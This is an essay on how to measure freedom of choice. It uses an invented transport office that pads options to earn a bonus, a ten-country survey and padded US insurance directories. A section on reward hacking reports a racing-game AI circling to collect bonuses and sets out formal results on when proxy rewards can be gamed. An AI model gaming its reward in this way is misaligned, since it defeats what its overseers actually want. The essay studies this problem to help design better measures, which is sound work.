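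Fayard and colleagues compare three sets, valuing each option by the sum of its two scores. A contains only (10, 3). B contains eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each totaling 9. C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Set | Best option's value | Φ with plain values | Φ with squared values | Φ with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| B | 9 | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
| C | 12 | 210 | 1,475.8 | 83.5 |

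Each set ranks first under one version of the measure, so the ranking depends on the choice of φ as well as on the options. Fayard and colleagues regard this choice as a way to represent different attitudes to freedom, and they leave how to find out a person's φ to later work.

Their measure removes the most obvious useless options, but it doesn't resolve the paradox. Suppose Ana rates commutes from 0 to 10 for speed and for time to read, and values a point of speed twice as much as a point of reading. The train scores (8, 2), so it is worth 18 to her. A three-hour bus scores (1, 9) and is worth only 11, but it still adds to the measure because it is better than the train for reading. With plain values, {train} scores 144. Adding the bus raises this to 189.5, while adding a faster train at (9, 2), which Ana would take, raises it only to 180. To maximize the measure, the office would therefore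 add the bus rather than the faster train.

The measure can also fail to increase when someone gains their favourite option. Suppose a motorcycle would get Ana to work fastest, but she can't read on it, so it scores (10, 0). That is worth 20 to her, more than the original train, but adding it leaves the measure at 144. The new combinations it makes available lie along a line, which has no area. This doesn't contradict Fayard and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees an increase only when the added option is undominated and has a positive score on every dimension.

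Squaring the values helps with the three-hour bus, though no choice of φ would make the motorcycle count. After squaring, the faster train adds about twice as much as the bus does. Higher powers would reduce the bus's share further, but they would also move the measure closer to the best-option rule, under which the office could cancel everything except Ana's favourite with almost no loss in its score.

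## Whether a worthless option adds any freedom

Several of the measures described so far give Ana's transport office credit for the three-hour bus. Ian Carter, who proposed measuring available action in units of space and time, would not consider this a fault, though it has looked like one so far. If the bus makes Ana freer, even though she would be foolish to take it, then an office that runs it to earn a bonus for freedom has supplied what the city agreed to pay for. The city might regret the contract, but the office hasn't gamed the measure. On Carter's view, the office would still be cheating if it advertised bicycles that don't exist.

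### Carter's argument that it does

Carter (1995), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, distinguishes Ana's freedom to do particular things, such as taking the train, from the amount of freedom she has overall. The freedom to take the train gets its value from whatever is good about taking the train. Carter holds that overall freedom has a further value, which he calls non-specific because it doesn't depend on what the options are.

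*Grounding Equal Freedom*, Costella's (2021) interview with Carter, covers the rest of the argument. People who call for more freedom, or for equal freedom, usually assume that freedom is valuable as such. If it is, its value must depend partly on how much of it someone has. We can't measure this by rating her options, because we would only be adding up their value and calling the total freedom. So a measure of freedom has to leave out what the options are worth, and on such a measure the three-hour bus adds some freedom.

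Carter agrees with the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka that a measure based on the value of options makes talk of overall freedom redundant. Dworkin and Kymlicka conclude that we should drop such talk, while Carter concludes that we need a different kind of measure.

Much therefore depends on whether freedom is valuable as such, and Carter has two main reasons for thinking so. One is that we don't know what we will want later, or which activities will turn out to be worthwhile, so it helps to have options in general and not just the ones that look good today. But this supports only options whose value we don't know, and we already know that the three-hour bus is worse than the ordinary one. Ana might one day become the keen reader who enjoys it, but the chance is small, and it doesn't depend on how much space and time the journey takes up, which is what Carter's units measure.

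His other reason is that choosing makes us agents. Someone who has to take whatever comes isn't running her own life. This is a good reason to give Ana a second option, a much weaker reason to give her a tenth, and hardly any reason to put a rotten apple beside a good one. Carter can reply that having a choice is different from making one. *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino 2014) cites a passage where Carter says that having the option of doing something worthless can be good even if doing it would be bad. That is consistent, but it restates the claim without giving a new reason to believe it.

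The philosopher Matthew Kramer keeps most of Carter's view but gives some weight to quality. He measures freedom mainly by the physical extent of the actions open to a person, then adjusts the result with "evaluative multipliers" so that more valuable freedoms count for more. On his measure, the three-hour bus could still add freedom, but less than a tram that took up as much space and time.

Kramer says the multipliers should be based only on the values that freedom in general serves. Carter told Costella that this doesn't help, because setting the multipliers still means rating the freedom to do one particular thing against the freedom to do another. Carter seems right that Kramer's measure mixes two kinds of value. A city that wanted useful transport might still prefer Kramer's measure, since it could give the worst bus a tiny multiplier. But officials would then be judging options again,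 which Carter's measure was meant to avoid.

### Rose, Vasilij and a thousand buses

Pellegrino rejects Carter's conclusion but offers a good example in its favour. Vasilij and Rose are contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where he has no alternative, and Rose lives in New York, where she has nine. Pellegrino stipulates that being a communist is the only valuable option either of them has. Both get what they want, yet Rose's life seems better. Since her extra options have no value, her greater freedom must make the difference.

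But the stipulation is hard to keep in mind. We tend to imagine Rose joining another party or ignoring politics, which many people have good reason to do. If her nine extra options were nine ways of standing on one leg, it would be far from obvious that she was better off than Vasilij.

Pellegrino's main objection to Carter is that if every valueless option adds some value by adding freedom, then for any set that contains a valuable option, some larger set of only valueless options is better overall. He calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion". By this reasoning, enough pointless buses in Ana's city would be better than a train.

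Carter doesn't have to accept this. He holds that the value of particular options matters too, so he can give the train's usefulness a lot of weight. The pointless buses are then certain to outweigh the train only if the value of extra freedom grows without limit. If each new option adds less than the one before, their total value might never outweigh it. Carter would need to explain why the value levels off, and he could use the argument from agency, which supports a second option much better than a tenth. But then a worthless option would also add very little once Ana has a few good ones.

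Pellegrino himself proposes that freedom has no value in itself but makes valuable options more valuable. He compares it to the silly jokes that are part of a good friendship and would be worth nothing outside it. On this view, no set of pointless buses, however large, is better than a set that includes the train along with other options. But Pellegrino still ranks a set with one valuable option and nine valueless ones above a set with one of each. So once the train is running, the office can raise the value of Ana's set by adding useless buses, because they supposedly make her choice of the train worth more.

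### Sen's defective car

Sen argued against counting worthless options with the example of someone who already has a car available and is offered another much like it, but with a defective gearbox. Her opportunities are no worse with the extra car, but Sen wrote that she could reasonably judge them to be no better, because she couldn't possibly do better with it than without it.

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, states the principle that adding options doesn't increase the intrinsic value of a person's freedom of choice if every rational person must prefer some existing option to the new ones. He grants that adding them might increase the amount of freedom "in some trivial sense".

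Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, also separates the amount of freedom from its value, but unlike Gustafsson he thinks freedom is valuable in itself. In his view, the quality of the options affects how valuable freedom is as such, not how much of it there is. The three-hour bus could then make Ana freer while adding little or nothing of value. Carter would disagree, because he regards the extent of freedom as its value measured in terms of freedom itself.

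Many people would still feel that a government wronged Ana if it banned the three-hour bus. Gustafsson suggests that in such cases we may object to the law itself rather than to the loss of the option. That seems plausible, since few people would feel the same way if the bus company stopped running the service because it had no passengers.

Sen's principle has a price, though. Gustafsson combines it with four other conditions on the intrinsic value of freedom of choice:

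- If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both is better than having just one of them.
- Adding options never makes a person's freedom of choice worse.
- No one-option set offers better freedom of choice than any other.
- The ranking is transitive.

These conditions can't all hold together with Sen's principle. People can reasonably disagree about the train and the bicycle, so {train, bicycle} is better than {train}. Adding the free ten-minute taxi, which every reasonable commuter prefers to both, gives {taxi, train, bicycle}, which is at least as good as {train, bicycle}. But by Sen's principle this larger set is no better than {taxi}, since the train and the bicycle are both worse than the taxi. So {taxi} must be better than {train}, even though neither offers any choice. This result is a variation on Jones and Sugden's theorem, with conditions that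 are weaker in some crucial respects.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Someone who is sure that it has intrinsic value could instead give up Sen's principle, as the counting rule does, and accept that dominated options add value. This would be a better argument for Carter's side than the story of Rose and Vasilij. But one could also keep Sen's principle and hold that adding an option can make freedom of choice worse, on the grounds that the taxi leaves Ana with nothing to think about. Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 rule, which counts only the options that come first for some reasonable person, has this result, since adding the taxi lowers Ana's score. Unlike their earlier rule of counting every option, it adds nothing for the three-hour bus as long as the ordinary bus is running, and it satisfies the other four conditions.

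### Options worth refusing

Some options seem to matter even when the person is certain to turn them down. Sen gives the example of a fasting person, who, unlike a starving one, has food to refuse. Walker (2020) similarly argues that accounts of patient choice usually focus on the act of choosing and so miss cases in which having the option is what matters. For example, a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may be glad that her doctors offered it.

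Food and transfusions are not worthless options, however. Many people have reason to choose them, which is why refusing them means something. A bribe is a harder case. Even if no decent official has good enough reason to accept one, the chance to refuse it may be worth having, because an official who turns down a bribe shows her honesty, and she couldn't have done so if nobody had offered it.

Even so, the money has some appeal, and the refusal shows honesty only because the official resists that appeal. This fits Costella's condition that an option can help people express themselves only if they have at least one concern that doesn't rank it below the best option available. The three-hour bus is slower and more expensive than the ordinary bus on the same route, so Ana has nothing to resist. An office could still pad a set with options for people to turn down, but those options would have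 to tempt them in some way.

### The objection about diversity

*Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* raises a different objection to Carter's measure. Both sides accept that a more varied set of freedoms offers more freedom if everything else is equal. But variety seems to depend on how significantly the options differ, and what counts as significant seems to depend on what we value. If so, a measure that ignores value can't track variety. Carter claims that his physical measure handles variety as well as any value-based one. The article argues that it doesn't, and that this failure casts serious doubt on the project of measuring freedom without judging the options. The ballot paper discussed earlier illustrates the difficulty, since votes for very different parties involve almost the same movement.

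Carter has a partial defence. In the interview with Costella, he says his measure only has to be "value-free", meaning that its definition contains no ethical terms. Its designer can still have ethical reasons for measuring one physical dimension instead of another, and can revise the measure if its results clash with common sense. So Carter can accept Sugden's objection that any choice of measure reflects somebody's values.

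But if ethical reasons can determine what we measure, they can also determine how much a worthless option adds. For instance, a city could count the places Ana can reach within an hour. That definition contains no ethical terms, and the three-hour bus adds nothing to the count while the ordinary bus is running. So even if Carter is right that a measure of freedom must be value-free, not every worthless option has to raise the score.

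### What people in ten countries say

Philosophers on both sides appeal to judgements they expect most people to share. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these judgements on 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who each need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital. Their insurance plans let them choose from different hospitals. The surgery is equally good everywhere, but an independent agency has rated each hospital from 1 to 100 per cent for its staff (excluding doctors) and for its comfort. The participants compared 15 pairs of plans, and no plan offered more than three hospitals. For each pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan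 was better, all things considered.

In four of the pairs, both plans included a hospital rated 70 for staff and 90 for comfort and another rated 71 and 89. One plan also had a third hospital.

| Third hospital (staff, comfort) | Longer plan gives more freedom | Longer plan is better | Shorter plan is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75 | 75.3% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| 68, 88 | 66.9% | 40.7% | 14.5% |
| 60, 60 | 63.9% | 35.6% | 18.8% |
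| 20, 30 | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% |

The last three hospitals are worse than both of the others on both ratings, so they come close to being worthless options. Most participants still said each gave the patient more freedom. But fewer than half thought any of them made the plan better, and for the worst hospital, slightly more people thought it made the plan worse.

Participants separated freedom from quality even more sharply when one man had three mediocre hospitals and the other had a single excellent one. About 69 per cent said the man with three had more freedom, while 73 per cent said the other man had the better plan. But quality still affected some participants' judgments of freedom. When one man's only hospital scored 80 on both ratings and the other's scored 60, 55 per cent said they were equally free, as the axiom about no-choice situations requires, but 42 per cent said the man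 with the better hospital was freer.

Ferreira and colleagues then worked out which of 23 rules from the literature each participant seemed to be following. Each rule predicts a pattern of answers to the 15 comparisons. They assumed that a person follows one rule but sometimes answers at random, and they assigned each participant the rule that best explained her answers.

| Type of rule | Judging freedom | Judging which plan is better |
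|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on the number of options | 68% | 16% |
| Based mainly on the best option | 11% | 37% |
| Based on reasonable preferences | 3% | 16% |

When judging freedom, 38 per cent of participants followed the plain counting rule alone. The best-option rule was the most common single rule for judging the plans overall, but only 14 per cent followed it. The rules fitted the freedom judgements better, with the estimated share of random answers averaging 21 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the overall judgements.

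The differences between countries were modest. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, Ferreira and colleagues estimated that the share of people who judged freedom by rules based on the number of options ranged from 57 per cent in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal. For overall judgements, the share using these rules ranged from 8 per cent in Japan to 24 per cent in Turkey.

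The fastest quarter of participants were less likely to count options, which suggests that counting wasn't a lazy shortcut. Participants followed the plain counting rule somewhat more often when the question about freedom came first (42 per cent) than when the question about the best hospital came first (34 per cent).

Ferreira and colleagues also claim that most people value freedom for its own sake. They look at cases where a participant says that one plan gives more freedom but that its best hospital is no better than the other plan's. If she still calls the freer plan better, they conclude that she values freedom for its own sake. Participants called the freer plan better in 48 per cent of these cases, and 85 per cent of those who faced any such case did so at least once.

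One of the supporting figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes people who did not value the extra hospital. For the hospital rated 20 and 30, about 49 per cent of the 3,403 relevant answers, or roughly 1,660, met the test. Ferreira and colleagues cite this as evidence that people value choice itself, since such a bad hospital has little practical use. But their test counts a preference for either plan. Only about 1,200 participants called the longer plan better, so at least 450 of the 1,660 must have preferred the shorter plan and said that it gave more freedom. Still, about a quarter of all participants thought that including the hospital made the plan better.

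The survey is good evidence of how people use the phrase "freedom of choice" and what they value when they judge other people's options with nothing at stake themselves. It can't show which measure is right. Carter could cite the answers about freedom and Gustafsson the answers about which plan is better, and neither would have to change his mind. Participants also saw two finished plans without being told what the extra hospital had cost or why the insurer had included it. Someone can believe a terrible hospital adds a little freedom without believing that anyone should pay an insurer to add it.

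## Which measures reward an optimizer for padding

If a city pays its transport office for the freedom it provides, the options the office adds will depend on how the city measures freedom and what each kind of option costs. The following test compares the main measures, using invented prices and values for illustration.

Suppose Ana's only way to work is a bus, which is worth 5 to her. The office has 12 units of money to spend on new options and wants the highest score it can get.

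| Possible purchase | Cost | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Recoloured bus | 1 | 5 |
| Odd journey | 2 | 0.5 |
| Train | 6 | 7 |
| Cycle path | 6 | 6 |

The recoloured buses run on the same route and at the same times as the old bus. The odd journeys, such as one by raft and another by sedan chair, differ from the bus and from each other, but nobody would take any of them. The office can buy as many of these as it can afford, but only one train and one cycle path. An office that cared about Ana and her neighbours would presumably buy the train and the path, which together use up the budget.

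Counting reasonable choices also requires a list of preferences. Suppose the list contains the preferences of three commuters, one who likes the train best, one the bicycle and one the bus. None of them cares what colour a bus is, so buses that differ only in colour count as one option. All three would rather take the bus than any odd journey.

| Measure that sets the bonus | What the office buys | Resulting score | Score for train and path |
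|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 12 recoloured buses | 13 | 3 |
| Counting dissimilar kinds | 6 odd journeys | 7 | 3 |
| Adding up the values | 12 recoloured buses | 65 | 18 |
| Best option only | train, then anything or nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Best option first, then number | train and 6 recoloured buses | 7, with 8 options | 7, with 3 options |
| Leximax | train and path | 7, then 6, then 5 | the same |
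| Counting reasonable choices | train and path | 3 | 3 |
| The same count, once the list includes someone who loves odd journeys | 6 odd journeys | 7 | 3 |

Under three of the measures, Ana gets no new way to work that she would want. Under the best-option rule, the office gives her the train, but its score doesn't depend on how it spends the other 6 units and wouldn't fall if it canceled the bus. If the number of options breaks ties, the office spends those 6 units on paint.

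Leximax does surprisingly well. Adding a recoloured bus still raises a set's ranking, but leximax compares the second-best options before any lower ones, so no number of buses worth 5 makes up for a bicycle worth 6. A measure can therefore give some credit for padding without leading the office to buy padding in place of something useful.

### Free additions

If recoloured buses cost nothing, the office would still buy the train and the path under leximax, but it would also add as many of these buses as it could.

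A measure rewards padding if it is strictly monotonic, meaning that adding any option to any set increases measured freedom. Counting options has this property, as do the rules that mix quality with number. Adding up the options' values also has it, as long as every value is positive. An office judged by such a measure always gains by adding an option it can add for free, whatever else the measure includes.

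If a measure is monotonic but not strictly monotonic, adding some new option to some set leaves the score unchanged, so the measure treats that option as worthless in that set. In Puppe and Xu's terms, the option is not essential, and strict monotonicity is the special case in which every option is essential in every set. A monotonic measure therefore either raises the score for every added option or includes a judgement about which additions are worthless.

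Measures that penalise additions, such as the averaging rules, escape this choice, but they give the office a reason to take good options away.

Once a measure includes a judgement about which options are worthless, the office can try to change that judgement. If the city counts dissimilar kinds of transport, the office will argue that the options differ more than they appear to. If officials agree that a red bus and a blue bus are different kinds, the office can go back to buying 12 recoloured buses and score 13.

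The last row of the table shows the same thing happening to a list of preferences. The new member likes all six odd journeys equally and prefers them to everything else, so they tie for first place in her ordering and all of them count. If she had a single favourite, say the raft, only the raft would count. The office could then buy the train and the raft for 8 units and score 3, as much as it gets from the train and the path for 12. To reach 7, it would need six enthusiasts, each with a different favourite.

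If the test had not merged the copies into one option, ties would also make every recoloured bus count, like the train listed twice. The office would then score 13 by buying 12 of them. Puppe and Xu suggest avoiding tied duplicates by allowing only strict orderings, which have no ties. But they also show that several strict orderings can replace any ordering with ties and together pick out the same best options. If the list included one bus lover who slightly prefers red and another who slightly prefers blue, both buses would count again. Strict orderings therefore help only if whoever writes the list breaks all such ties in the same way.

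Effective freedom, which ranks one set of options at least as high as another if every person on the list can do at least as well with it, rewards padding less. With the original three commuters, the train and the path are the best purchase, since together with the bus they give everyone a favourite. After the enthusiast joins, pleasing everyone would cost 14 units, so the office can please only three of the four, and the measure doesn't rank the three ways of doing so. A second odd journey adds nothing under this measure, because the enthusiast is already as well off as she can be with one. The drawback is that a ranking with gaps gives the city no number to multiply by a bonus.

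### What a point costs

Few additions are free, so in practice the choice between padding and a real option depends on their prices. If the city pays by the number of options, a point costs the office 1 unit when it buys a recoloured bus and 6 when it buys the train. The recoloured bus is the better buy as long as it costs less than 6 units. If the city pays by the sum of the options' values, the recoloured bus brings 5 points per unit spent and the train about 1.2, so the bus is the better buy as long as it costs less than about 4.3 units.

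Inspections make padding less rewarding, but perhaps not by enough to deter it. Suppose an inspector catches four in five recoloured buses and strikes them off the list. Each unit spent on copies still earns a fifth of a point on average, while each unit spent on the train earns a sixth. Without a fine, the inspector has to catch more than five in six before the office prefers the train.

Another approach, which Foster describes, is to add up the values of the options from best to worst, with weights that shrink down the list so that extra options count for less. If each weight is half the one before, the train and the path score 7 + 3 + 1.25 = 11.25. The train with six recoloured buses scores about 11.96, so the office still buys the copies. If each weight is a third of the one before, the train and the path score higher, 9.56 to 9.50. Weights that fall steeply enough produce leximax.

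The city could also use two measures at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when this can succeed. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only some results of that effort and turns them into a score that must never fall when the results improve.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Each unit of effort spent studying raises both marks by 2 points. A unit spent cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3 points, and a unit spent copying homework raises only the homework mark, also by 3. Studying is therefore the less efficient way to raise either mark alone. But matching one unit of studying on both marks takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or four-thirds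 of a unit in total. They prove that in such cases the teacher can weight the two marks so that the student does best by only studying. They also prove that if dishonest effort can match studying on every mark with less total effort, no scoring rule of this kind will get the student to study at all.

This applies to the transport office if the city measures both the number of dissimilar kinds and the total value of the options. The train adds one kind and 7 points of value for 6 units. One odd journey and two recoloured buses add one kind and 10.5 points for 4 units, and the office can spend the other 2 units on a second odd journey, so it does better than the train on both measures. As long as doing better on both brings a larger bonus, the office won't buy the train, however the city combines the measures. The same substitution beats the cycle path.

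But suppose an odd journey cost 5 units instead of 2. If the city used only the total value, the office would still buy 12 recoloured buses. If it used only the number of kinds, two odd journeys would score as much as the train and the path. If the city instead awarded 25 points for each new kind and 1 for each point of added value, the train and the path would earn 63 points, and the best alternative, the train with one odd journey and one recoloured bus, would earn 62.5. So two measures that each fail alone can work together, but only when padding both costs enough.

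### When a proxy is hackable

Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, face a similar problem. They train a system with a numerical reward, and it learns to behave in ways that earn more. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what they wanted. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of this failure. A policy, written π, is a rule for how the system acts in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy earns according to the proxy, and J₂(π) the average total according to the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

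J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward disagree about which of two policies is better, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. For the transport office, let π be buying the train and the path, and let π′ be buying 12 recoloured buses. The option count is 3 under π and 13 under π′, so counting is hackable for anyone who thinks the train and the path are the better purchase.

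In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, counting the clean rooms is an unhackable proxy, because two rooms are always worth more than one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting becomes hackable, because the attic and the bedroom together count for more than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5.

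The same test applies to the counting rule, with options in place of rooms. If the true value of a set is the sum of what its options contribute, counting is safe as long as no larger set is worth less than a smaller one. That requires the options to contribute fairly similar amounts. Padding violates this condition because a thirteenth bus on the same route adds almost nothing.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies when the set of policies includes randomised ones and leaves some room to adjust their probabilities in every direction. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards (ones that don't value every policy equally) can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in exactly the same order. An imperfect proxy must therefore reverse the true reward's ranking of at least one pair of policies. It can't differ only by scoring some policies as equal.

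A proxy can rank definite plans in the same order as the city does and still misrank a lottery between them. Suppose the city values doing nothing at 0, building only the path at 4, and building both the train and the path at 10. Counting reasonable choices gives these plans scores of 1, 2 and 3, which is the same order. Now consider a plan with a 45 per cent chance of building both and a 55 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its average score is 1.9, slightly below the path's 2, but its average value to the city is 4.5, above the path's 4. The proxy misranks the lottery because its scores don't reflect how much better one plan is than another for the city.

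The simplest version of the general argument works the same way. Under each reward, some mixture of the best and worst policies ties with a given policy. If the mixtures for the two rewards differ, a mixture halfway between them will rank above the given policy under one reward and below it under the other. Ruling out policies that score badly on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem still applies to the ones that remain. Requiring the system to act almost without randomness doesn't help either.

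A finite set of policies is more promising. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses a comparison. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later showed that the proof needs a further condition. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the result fails if all these descriptions lie on a single line. The correction is small, but the theorem is of limited practical help because the proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, and a city that already had the true reward would hardly need a proxy.

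### How much hackability matters

The definition is deliberately strict, since one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no optimizer would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They are less worried about policies that score badly on the proxy but are actually good, because an optimizer is unlikely to find them, just as a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. They also suggest measuring how many pairs a proxy misorders, or ignoring reversals that make little difference to the true reward.

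Even a reversal that an optimizer does find may only waste money. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that comparing results with the best possible result can't distinguish disappointing outcomes from harmful ones, and proposes comparing them with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. By that standard, 12 recoloured buses do Ana no harm apart from the money, because she still has her old bus. But if an office paid under the best-option rule bought the train and cancelled the bus to save money, commuters who depended on the bus would be worse off than if the office had done nothing.

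*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a similar but less strict definition of hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it calls such a proxy hackable if maximising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. Buying 12 recoloured buses is therefore hacking if the office used to build railways before the bonus came in, and its old spending made counts and real choice rise together, but not if the office would otherwise have done nothing.

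### Caps and minimum standards

A cap limits how much padding a city pays for, but it doesn't make the office buy anything better. Suppose the city counts at most three options. The office can buy two recoloured buses for 2 units and reach the maximum, the same score it would get by buying the train and the path for 12. If the city takes back the unspent money, it saves 10 units, but Ana still has only buses. The cap also doesn't help anyone decide which options to keep. With five options and a cap of three, removing any one of them, whether the train or the raft, leaves the score unchanged.

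A minimum standard, such as Puppe and Xu's rule of counting acceptable options, separates good options from bad ones. If an option has to be at least as good as the old bus to be acceptable, the odd journeys no longer add to the score. But the recoloured buses are as good as the old one, so the office buys 12 of them and scores 13. To get the train and the path, the city has to apply the minimum standard and also count similar options as one.

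The office might then try to bring an odd journey up to the standard. It would gain from this if the journey and the improvements together cost less than 6 units. Strictly, that wouldn't be padding, since a raft that is really as good as the bus is a useful addition. But the office might find it cheaper to make the raft look good to whoever rates it.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models that choice for people who need to pass a threshold and can either improve, which is hard but certain to work, or manipulate their results, which is easier but may fail. Those just below the threshold choose manipulation. The overall pattern of behaviour depends only on how hard and how effective each method is, so moving the threshold changes who improves and who manipulates, but not the pattern. If people are gaming a city's standard, the city therefore can't fix the problem just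 by raising the standard. It has to make quality harder to fake or easier to improve.

### Lists the office can't edit

When the city counts reasonable choices, the best way left for the office to game the measure is to change the list of preferences. In the test, adding the enthusiast raises the office's best possible score from 3 to 7, so the office would pay up to the bonus for four points to get her accepted. The obvious precaution is to have people with no stake in the bonus write the list, and to finalize it before the office decides what to buy.

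The city could also use several independently written lists and pay according to the lowest count. If the enthusiast appears on one list but not on another, six odd journeys score 7 on the first and 1 on the second, so the office is paid for 1. The train and the path score 3 on both. To profit from odd journeys, the office would have to get an enthusiast onto every list. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach to AI systems, training them against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

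The drawback is that an unusual but serious preference also has to appear on every list before it counts. Using the lowest score also fails when an optimizer can pad all the measures at once with few resources. As long as odd journeys take 2 units to provide, no way of combining the number of kinds with total value, including taking the lower of the two scores, gets the train built.

Keeping the measure secret is a weaker precaution. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can often work out how an evaluation operates by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who already know.

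Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting the optimization, unless one stops maximising a reward. The city could restrict the office to a short list of approved projects. If only the train and the path were on it, even plain counting would lead the office to buy both. But then the officials who approved the projects would have largely decided what to buy, and the count would add very little.

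### A floor instead of a target

A crude measure does less damage if the city requires a minimum score and gives no credit for exceeding it. Suppose the office must give Ana at least three options but can spend the rest of its budget as it likes. It can meet the requirement with two recoloured buses, which leaves 10 units for other things. When the count was a target, the office spent all 12 units on padding. Padding can still waste money under a minimum requirement, but only as much as it costs to meet it.

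Effective freedom works better as a floor. The city could require that every commuter on its list keep a best option at least as good as her current one. That would stop the office from cancelling the bus after building the train, because the commuter who likes the bus best would lose out. The office would gain nothing by adding odd journeys, since it gets no credit for additions. Gaps in the ranking also matter less, because the city can refuse any change unless it knows that the new set is at least as good as the old one for everybody.

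But the office also meets this floor by doing nothing, so the floor gives it no reason to build the train. To get a train, the city has to decide that it wants one and pay for it. Kleinberg and Raghavan observe that an evaluator who can see exactly what someone does can reward the desired actions directly. The city can do this here because it can easily see whether a railway is being built.

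## Padded menus in health insurance

Ana's transport office is an invented example, so it does whatever is profitable at the prices chosen for it. Real health insurers in the United States can cheaply lengthen two lists of options, one of doctors and one of the plans they sell, and regulators have tried to control what goes on both.

### Doctors who don't answer

Many American health plans pay much less, or nothing, when a patient sees a doctor who has no contract with the insurer. The doctors under contract make up the plan's network, and the insurer publishes a directory of them. A long directory can attract customers and help satisfy regulators. Medicare is the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is its private alternative. Medicare Advantage insurers send network data to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs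 Medicare, and CMS reviews whether the networks are adequate.

In 2023 the New York Attorney General's office tested the directories of 13 insurers. Staff called listed mental health providers and posed as people seeking care for a relative, sometimes a child. Newsday's *Health insurers not providing adequate mental health coverage, attorney general says* reports that staff tried 396 providers and only 56, or 14 per cent, offered an appointment. The rest didn't respond, weren't in the network or weren't taking new patients.

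Before a hearing in May 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee made similar calls to 120 mental health listings, ten from each of 12 Medicare Advantage plans in six states. They could make an appointment 18 per cent of the time, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group.

Both samples are small and cover only mental health care, where providers are scarce, so they don't show how bad directories are in general. The Medicare Rights Center also cites a 2018 CMS finding that 52 per cent of the provider locations in Medicare Advantage directories were inaccurate. That figure doesn't measure how many doctors are unavailable, since a patient may still find a doctor whose address is out of date.

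Most of the failed listings in New York were unavailable options, like the transport office's missing bicycles. Providers who had stopped taking new patients are a less clear case because they are still real options for their existing patients, so the accuracy of a listing can depend on which plan member is reading it.

### Padding or neglect

None of this proves that insurers padded their directories on purpose. *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026), from the American Institutes for Research, warns that insurers might intentionally misrepresent their networks, either in directories or in the data they send to CMS. It describes this as a risk and doesn't claim to show that it is common.

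A test call can show that a doctor is unavailable but not why the insurer listed her. The most incriminating detail from New York is that an insurer kept listing several providers who had repeatedly told it they were not in its network, though it may have been careless rather than dishonest. One of the insurers, Capital District Physicians' Health Plan, said that some providers don't report that they have stopped taking patients. The insurers' trade association blamed a shortage of staff across mental health care, which would explain why so many practices were full but not why directories included providers outside the network.

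Carelessness alone could make a directory too long. A doctor whom the insurer wrongly leaves out may lose patients, so she has a reason to complain. A doctor who has left the network has less reason to ask the insurer to remove an old entry, and the insurer may benefit from keeping it. Insurers would then correct errors that shorten the list sooner than errors that lengthen it. An investigator could look for this by comparing the number of contracted doctors missing from the directory with the number of listed doctors who are unavailable. Finding many more unavailable doctors than missing ones would not prove that the insurer padded the list deliberately, though finding similar numbers of each would be evidence against it.

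When insurers are scored by counting the names they list, a stale entry raises the score as much as a fraudulent one. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because a penalty for fraud deters only deliberate padding, while routine checks with a fine for every wrong entry would also give careless insurers a reason to correct their lists.

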